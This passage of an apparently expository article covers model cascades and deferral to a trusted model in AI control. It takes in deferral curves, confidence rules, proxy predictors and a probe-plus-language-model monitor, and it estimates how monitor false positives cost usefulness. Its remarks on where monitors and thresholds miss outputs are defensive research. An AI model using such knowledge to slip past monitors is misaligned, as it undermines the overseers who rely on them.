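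$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ideal}}(r) = \begin{cases} p_s + \dfrac{p_l - p_s}{1 - p_s}\,r & \text{if } r \le 1 - p_s,\\[6pt] p_l & \text{if } r > 1 - p_s.\end{cases}$$

Suppose the small model gets 70% of inputs right and the large one 90%. Deferring 5% of inputs at random raises accuracy by 1 percentage point, while ideal deferral raises it by 3.3 points. Ideal deferral reaches 90% accuracy once the cascade has deferred all 30% of inputs that the small model gets wrong.

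Rabanser and colleagues call this curve an upper bound, but a rule that also identified the large model's mistakes could beat it. They assume that the small model fails on every input that the large model gets wrong, so in this example the large model corrects only two thirds of the small model's errors. In *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence*, Warren and Dras (2025) define a stricter ideal that first defers only the inputs that the large model alone gets right. Deferring 5% of inputs this way raises accuracy by 5 points, and deferring 20% brings it to 90%.

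The curve can rise above the large model's accuracy if each model gets right some inputs that the other gets wrong. If only the large model is right on 25% of inputs and only the small model is right on 5%, the best cascade reaches 95% accuracy, and deferring every input lowers accuracy to the large model's 90%.

A perfect cascade is the worst case for deferral to a trusted model. If every false positive fell on a task that only the untrusted model could do, a 5% false positive rate would reduce usefulness by 0.05, five times the loss if the gap between the two models were the same on every task.

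Rabanser and colleagues developed Gatekeeper, additional training for the small model, to get closer to the ideal curve. The training makes the model more confident when it is correct and spreads its confidence evenly over all possible answers when it is wrong. They scored the result by dividing the area between the measured curve and the random line by the area between the ideal curve and the random line, so random deferral scores 0 and ideal deferral scores 1.

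Gatekeeper doubled this score on TinyImageNet, a set of small images to classify. For a language model answering school science questions from the ARC benchmark, it raised the score by a factor of 7 on the easy questions and 10 on the challenging ones. The score can't exceed 1, so the original model must have scored at most about 0.14 on the easy questions and 0.1 on the challenging ones, barely better than random deferral. For the image set CIFAR-100, Rabanser and colleagues list an improvement factor of 0.72, which would be a decline if taken literally. Telling the language model to answer "N" when it was uncertain didn't reliably help.

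The versions with the best scores were often less accurate on their own, because the extra training made the small model worse at difficult inputs. The score doesn't measure this loss, so a cascade can have a better score and still be less accurate. In the example above, a score of 0.3 gives an average accuracy of 82.1% over all deferral rates. If extra training doubled the score to 0.6 but lowered the small model's accuracy from 70% to 60%, the average would fall to 80.4%.

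### When one model's confidence is enough

Most cascades use only the small model's confidence to decide when to defer. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues prove in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) that this gives the best trade-off between accuracy and deferral rate only if confidence ranks inputs in the same order as the difference between the two models' chances of being right.

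A confidence rule, which defers the inputs where the first model is least confident, defers the most useful ones first when the second model is equally accurate on every input, but it can fail when the second model's accuracy varies. Suppose the first model has a 30% chance of being right on question A and the second model has a 35% chance, while on question B the chances are 60% and 95%. The rule defers A before B, although deferring B would raise the chance of a right answer by 35 percentage points and deferring A would raise it by only 5.

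Jitkrittum and colleagues tested this with a small model trained on all the categories in the ImageNet image collection and a larger model that specialized in dogs. They trained the specialist on every dog image and a varying share of the others. When the specialist was trained on all the other images too, taking its confidence into account made little difference. When it was trained on only 4% or 2% of them, a rule that used only the small model's confidence sent it many non-dog images, which it classified badly. Comparing the two models' confidence gave much better results.

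That comparison requires running the second model on every input, which a cascade is meant to avoid. Jitkrittum and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict from the first model's output where the second would do better. When the second model was a specialist, this network chose which inputs to defer better than the first model's confidence did, especially at low deferral rates. But when the specialist had also been trained on 8% of the images outside its specialty, its advantage was harder to predict, and one version of the network fit the training data but failed on new images.

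Operators who defer to a trusted model may be able to avoid this difficulty. Their second model is the weaker one and probably costs less to run, so they could run it on every task and use its confidence to estimate the gap.

Random labels also caused plain confidence to fail. When some categories in the training data had random labels, both models did badly on them, so deferring those images wasted computing time. In deferral to a trusted model, flagging such tasks would sacrifice almost no performance, because both models do equally badly on them. A task can therefore be very hard even when the performance gap between the models is small. A false positive sacrifices much more performance when the task is hard for the trusted model but manageable for the untrusted one.

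Warren and Dras apply the idea of predicting the second model's performance to language models. An 86-million-parameter model reads each multiple-choice question and predicts how confident the large model, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, would be. A second predictor combines this prediction with information from inside the small model, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, to find questions that only the large model would get right.

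Warren and Dras report the areas under their deferral curves, which let us estimate the average gap on deferred questions. The last two columns cover deferral rates up to 20%, and all the figures are approximate. MMLU is a collection of exam questions from many subjects.

| Questions | Gap on all questions | Gap on those deferred by the small model's confidence | Gap on those deferred by the combined method |
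|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, easy set | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| MMLU | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.30 |

Among the easy ARC questions, the gap was about three times as large for those the small model was least confident about as for the full set. On MMLU, the same kind of confidence rule raised the gap by only about a third. If a monitor's false positives fell on tasks like the low-confidence ARC questions, the operators would lose about three times as much usefulness as they had calculated from the average. The effect could be much smaller for a real monitor, because a suspicion score isn't designed to find hard tasks.

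The largest saving in compute was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The combined method deferred 15% of questions to match the accuracy that plain confidence reached by deferring 40%, which cut estimated compute by 42.5%. On BoolQ, predictions of the large model's confidence were no better than chance at identifying its correct answers, and using only the information from inside the small model worked slightly better, so the predictions don't explain the saving. They were most accurate on MMLU, where a quarter of the training data gave almost the same result as all of it. Operators might therefore need only a modest number of graded tasks to estimate where the trusted model will do badly, at least if its failures follow a pattern.

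### An activation probe before a language-model monitor

A cascade can also improve the monitor itself. McKenzie and colleagues trained an activation monitor, or *probe*, to detect high-stakes messages, and passed the cases it was unsure about to a language model to assess. The probe reads one layer of Llama 3.3 70B and uses about a millionth as much compute as a language-model monitor. The test set had 6,461 messages, half of them high-stakes, from six collections that included medical notes, mental-health posts and conversations about using software tools.

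McKenzie and colleagues ranked the messages by probe score and sent the ones closest to the middle to a second monitor. They varied the share sent from 10% to 100%. They averaged the two monitors' scores for those messages and kept the probe scores for the rest.

For every language model except the strongest, some combination with the probe had a higher average AUC than either monitor alone. A fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B running after the probe needed to read only 40% of the messages to do as well as it did alone on all of them. Adding a fine-tuned one-billion-parameter Gemma 3 improved the results even though it was worse than the probe, so the two probably made different mistakes. Adding the probe to the largest model, a prompted Llama 3.3 70B, didn't raise its best AUC, but the combination came close with a fraction of the compute.

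The comparison of combinations uses only AUC, so it doesn't show how much safety a combination would provide at a strict threshold. By itself, the best language model detected 55% of high-stakes messages at a 1% false positive rate, 12 percentage points more than the probe.

Choosing messages from the middle of the ranking also suits a test set where half the cases are positive. When attacks are rare, the middle consists of ordinary honest outputs, while the threshold for a 5% false positive rate is near the 95th percentile. A language model that read only the middle 40% would miss the outputs near the threshold. Sending it those outputs would be better, as would sending it everything the probe flags, which is how Claude Code's permission classifier uses its fast filter.

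Messages with probe scores far from the middle keep those scores even when the probe is wrong. McKenzie and colleagues found that the word "emergency" led the probe to classify a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes. A confident false positive like this might never reach the second monitor. Like plain confidence in other cascades, this selection rule is based only on the first monitor's uncertainty, not on where the second would do better.

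### Measuring the gap on flagged honest tasks

To learn how much usefulness is lost with each false positive, operators need to compare the trusted and untrusted models' work on flagged honest tasks. They can't learn this by improving the monitor or by checking the trusted model's score on a general benchmark. Without the comparison, if quality runs from 0 to 1 and the trusted model is never better, they know only that a 5% false positive rate reduces usefulness by between 0 and 0.05.

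A random sample of tasks is an inefficient way to narrow that range. Of 1,000 honest test tasks, a monitor with a 5% false positive rate flags about 50. If the difference in quality between the two models has a standard deviation of 0.5 across tasks, the average gap on those 50 has a margin of error of about 0.14. This makes usefulness uncertain by 0.007, nearly as much as the 0.01 loss in the constant-gap case. Halving that uncertainty would take 200 flagged honest tasks.

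Deferral produces such tasks in normal use. If the operators save the outputs that deferral replaces, they have both models' work on every flagged task, and people can grade the pairs without knowing which model produced which output. If one output in 1,000 is an attack and the *d* = 3 monitor runs at a 5% false positive rate, about 98% of flagged outputs are honest, so the attacks would hardly affect the average.

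Before lowering the threshold, operators also need to know the gap on honest tasks that score just below it. The trusted model hasn't done those tasks, so operators would have to run it on a sample of them.
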